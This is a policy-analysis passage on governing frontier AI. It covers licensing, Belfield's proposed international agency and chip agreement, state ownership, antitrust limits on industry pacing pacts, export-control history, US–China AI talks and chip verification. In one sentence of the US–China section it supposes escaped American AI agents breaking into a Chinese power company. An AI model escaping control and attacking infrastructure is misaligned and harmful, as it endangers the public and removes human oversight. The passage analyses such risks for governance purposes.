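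Amodei's licensing proposal would cost Anthropic more, because the government could use it to keep the company's best model off the market. In 2024, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and thought disclosure was the right first step. He now says the evidence has changed, especially since Mythos Preview. Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its proposal. When legislators start to bargain over the text, they will be able to see whether the company still defends the government's power to block a release.

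## Would public ownership or agreement between states close the gap?

An American licensing law could make OpenAI and Anthropic pass the same tests, but both would still depend on sales, and the law wouldn't bind a developer in Beijing. Some proposals would therefore have governments own or run part of frontier development, so that release dates no longer depend on profit. Others would have companies and states agree to slow down together, so that being careful doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage.

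### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) borrows from how states handle nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) places restrictions on nuclear exports to states that don't comply with the agency's safeguards.

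His plan starts with domestic regulation. A developer would notify its government before a training run above a set size, and might later need approval. The developer would have to protect its model weights from theft, and the largest data centres would report how their chips were used. After independent tests, a regulator would decide whether the developer could release the model. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

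An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that members followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It would begin with joint testing by national AI safety institutes and add data centre inspections last. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model agreement on inspections.

Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states the agency found compliant. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that broke the rules could keep its existing chips but would gradually fall behind. Suppliers would give each chip an identity number and record every transfer, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start the register. Later chips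 could contain a component that slows or stops the chip unless it regularly receives outside approval.

The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. It would begin as a pilot, grow if that worked, and eventually absorb the companies' own projects.

All four institutions depend on computing power staying concentrated. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which very few companies could afford. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the chip agreement. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, meant that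 leading models no longer needed large clusters.

The assumption has held up fairly well for the largest training runs, but less well for dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in July 2026, although no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Belfield expected extra scrutiny to start. He wanted regulators to raise that threshold over time, but K3's result suggests they might have to lower it, which would mean watching more companies and chips. He also judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was fairly small, but later investigations make that hard to maintain.

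Withholding chips is also a poor way to discipline the United States, where Nvidia and most of the leading developers are based. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off supplies, but both rely on American military protection. Other governments may object that the agreement divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that aren't. Belfield expects this complaint because critics of the NPT make it too.

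### Degrees of public control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes forms of state control ranging from reporting duties to the seizure of a company. It considers a gradual increase in American control much more likely than a sudden takeover, which would raise problems of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law. Each form of control weakens a different commercial incentive and gives officials new incentives.

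| Form of control | Commercial incentive it weakens | State incentive it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Skipping tests that a large customer demands | Getting models with fewer limits on military use |
| Public stake | None, since the company still wants sales | Income from the same sales |
| Special share with a veto | Releasing early to please investors | Using the veto for jobs or political favours |
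| Joint project of allied states | Competition among the members' companies | Secrecy, and a larger national share of the benefits |
| Nationalisation | Profit from release | Military advantage, secrecy and concentrated power |

Purchasing conditions are the easiest to introduce, but they affect only companies that want the contract, and officials may ask for the wrong things. The Pentagon, for example, used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to drop limits on its models.

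The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and according to The Cairo Review, Trump showed interest in June 2026 in taking stakes in AI developers. If the Treasury owned 10% of an Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, a delayed release that cut the company's value by 5% would reduce the value of its stake by $7.5 billion, which would give officials a financial reason to oppose the delay. The stake also wouldn't let officials stop a release, because the founders' vehicle will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

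A special share gives the state a veto but no profit. Britain holds such shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, mainly to prevent foreign control. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker, and reportedly used it within months to keep an Illinois plant running. Saving those jobs may have been worthwhile, but the episode suggests that a president with a veto over AI companies would be pressed to use it for purposes other than safety. A share that allowed a veto only when a model failed defined tests would be safer, and would work much like a licence applied to one company at a time.

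Nationalisation has the strongest case under the release formula. A state has no outside shareholders, and its citizens suffer much of the harm from a bad release, so it ought to count nearly all of that harm. But the officials who decide don't suffer it personally. The US government owned all the country's fissile material after 1946, yet in the 1950s its Atomic Energy Commission assured people living near the Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous. Congress did not agree to compensate victims until 1990. The commission also promoted civilian nuclear power while regulating it, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. A state AI laboratory could easily have the same conflict of interest, with more of its work classified.

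A military owner may also want a powerful model sooner than a company does. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model for mass surveillance, but nobody at the company could refuse if the government owned it. Belfield's partnership would reduce this danger by giving several governments a say, provided the smaller members had real votes and access to the work.

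Merging companies also doesn't end a race between countries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) have a 45% chance of disaster when μ = 2 and everyone knows everyone's capability. Two teams that consider each other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1) have a 42% chance. Replacing five commercial rivals with an American and a Chinese state project could therefore reduce the risk of disaster very little, unless the two states were less hostile than those two teams.

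China is not close to nationalising its AI developers, according to The Cairo Review, although it is often thought to be. Beijing can steer them through model filings, procurement and access to computing power, so it has less need to own them. A takeover could make the companies less useful by driving away researchers and slowing product development.

### An agreement among companies

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step.

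According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails that month while his officials discussed them with China.

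So far the companies have promised the cheapest part, embedded evaluators, who can find problems and tell outsiders about them but whose presence doesn't delay a release. Coordinating the pace of development would cost the companies a lot of money, and their incentives differ. A leader can accept a slowdown that preserves its lead, but a company that is behind might never catch up.

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to hold back releases, even if they want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for six months, customers would have less choice, and both companies could keep their prices up. Criminal violations carry fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison terms of up to ten years for their managers. Harmed customers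 can sue for three times their losses.

A safety motive may not help much in defending an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous and said, in effect, that such arguments should be made to Congress.

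This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting the charge. AI companies that met to discuss how fast to move could likewise agree to delay an expensive safeguard.

AI companies have some lawful ways to coordinate. They can share test methods and warnings about incidents, as long as each decides alone when to release. They can lobby together for a law that slows everyone. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, although its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives participants a defence against competition claims. Officials used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.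 Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but a much smaller one if the president supports the pact.

### Why export control regimes act slowly

Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek. States have coordinated controls before, with mixed results.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. A member generally needed every other member's consent to make an exception for a listed item. CoCom worked reasonably well because its members had a common adversary and made most of the advanced equipment. Still, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan evaded the controls for profit. It sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials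 that the machines were a simpler model.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is looser because each member decides its own licences and cannot veto another's sales. Changes to the common list still need consensus, so Russia, a member, can block a control aimed at itself. Security researchers complained that the wording of the 2013 control on spyware also covered their work. The members rewrote it in 2017, but the American version took effect only in 2022, nine years after the original control. Several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

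Smaller groups of states can move faster. In 2024 the United States and some allies began to adopt matching national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking tools without waiting for Wassenaar. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but the list does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, both of which Belfield's chip agreement would need. The signatories plan joint working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles".

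### What the US–China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans focused on misuse of AI and the Chinese on American restrictions, and official contact then largely stalled. Mythos appears to have revived interest in talks, because American controls on such a model would achieve little if China published an equivalent. A review that slowed only American companies would also help Chinese developers catch up.

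The next attempt began in September 2026, when China and the US held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another round due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

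A channel between Washington and Beijing could be valuable if, say, escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

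UDN reported that the November round was set for the 27th. It isn't clear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major military actions".

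The difference matters, and no text settles it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An earlier, narrower understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons did appear in the official accounts of a 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden.

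Nothing announced so far limits how either country trains, releases or exports civilian models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes an international agency unlikely while he is president.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a neutral technical body that would set standards on cyber-attacks, bioweapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test models from every country against these standards, and American cloud companies and download sites could host a foreign open-weight model only after it had passed. Chinese developers want American users, so they would have a commercial reason to take the tests. People could still download a failed model from a site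 elsewhere, but the scheme would be easier to start than a treaty and would treat Chinese and American models alike.

### What inspectors would need to see

How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what the states promise. A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest promise to check, because inspectors don't need to know what a model has learned. Belfield describes an auditor sending a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

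The time a chip takes to reply can also show roughly where it is. Belfield puts the extra delay from a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but light takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel about 8,000 kilometres, so the check is easier than he suggests. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean a bad connection.

Inspectors on site wouldn't need to open every machine to check for tampering with the chips. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre had been altered, a random check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. To find undeclared data centres, states would need satellite images, electricity records and intelligence, as well as a good register of chip sales. Any register started now would have gaps, because some chips have already been smuggled.

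A promise that models are safe is much harder to verify. Inspectors might need the weights, training data and code, which spies would also want. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts are likely to treat such access as a red line, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. Testing models through hosted access exposes fewer secrets, but a developer could show inspectors one model and use another. Countries may therefore have to start by agreeing on test methods and testing their own models, while inspectors check only the computing power.

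### Denial or bargaining counter?

Chip controls are the strongest pressure the United States has on China in AI. Officials could use them to keep Chinese developers behind, or offer to relax them in return for inspections and safety rules. It is hard to do both, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions if it believes the controls will stay regardless, but selling it chips as a reward would help Chinese developers build stronger models.

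Suppose China could get American chips in return for accepting inspections and limits. On these terms alone, the deal is worth taking if the value of American chips over China's own, multiplied by the chance that Washington keeps supplying them, is greater than the cost of the inspections and limits. With invented values of $100 billion for the gain and $60 billion for the cost, that chance has to be above 60%. If Chinese chips improve until the gain is only $50 billion, the deal isn't worth taking even if Washington is certain to keep supplying chips.

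An American offer of chips in exchange for concessions seems to have little credibility or value at present. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025, and Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts doubt any American commitment would survive a change of politics. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, so permission to buy that chip won't win many concessions. Newer chips would be worth more to Beijing but more dangerous to sell.

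Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are also reducing the value of the controls. It recommends that allies agree to add limits on large-scale use of models and checks on cloud customers. These measures would make the controls harder to evade, but they would give Beijing more restrictions to resent. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting did not resolve the chip disputes.

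Belfield's proposals suggest a possible compromise in which a compliant state gets chips that can't form large clusters, or that stop working if the supplier withdraws its approval. Washington could then relax the controls without giving up its power to restore them. But Beijing was already suspicious of the H20, and would have far more reason to refuse a chip that Washington could openly switch off.
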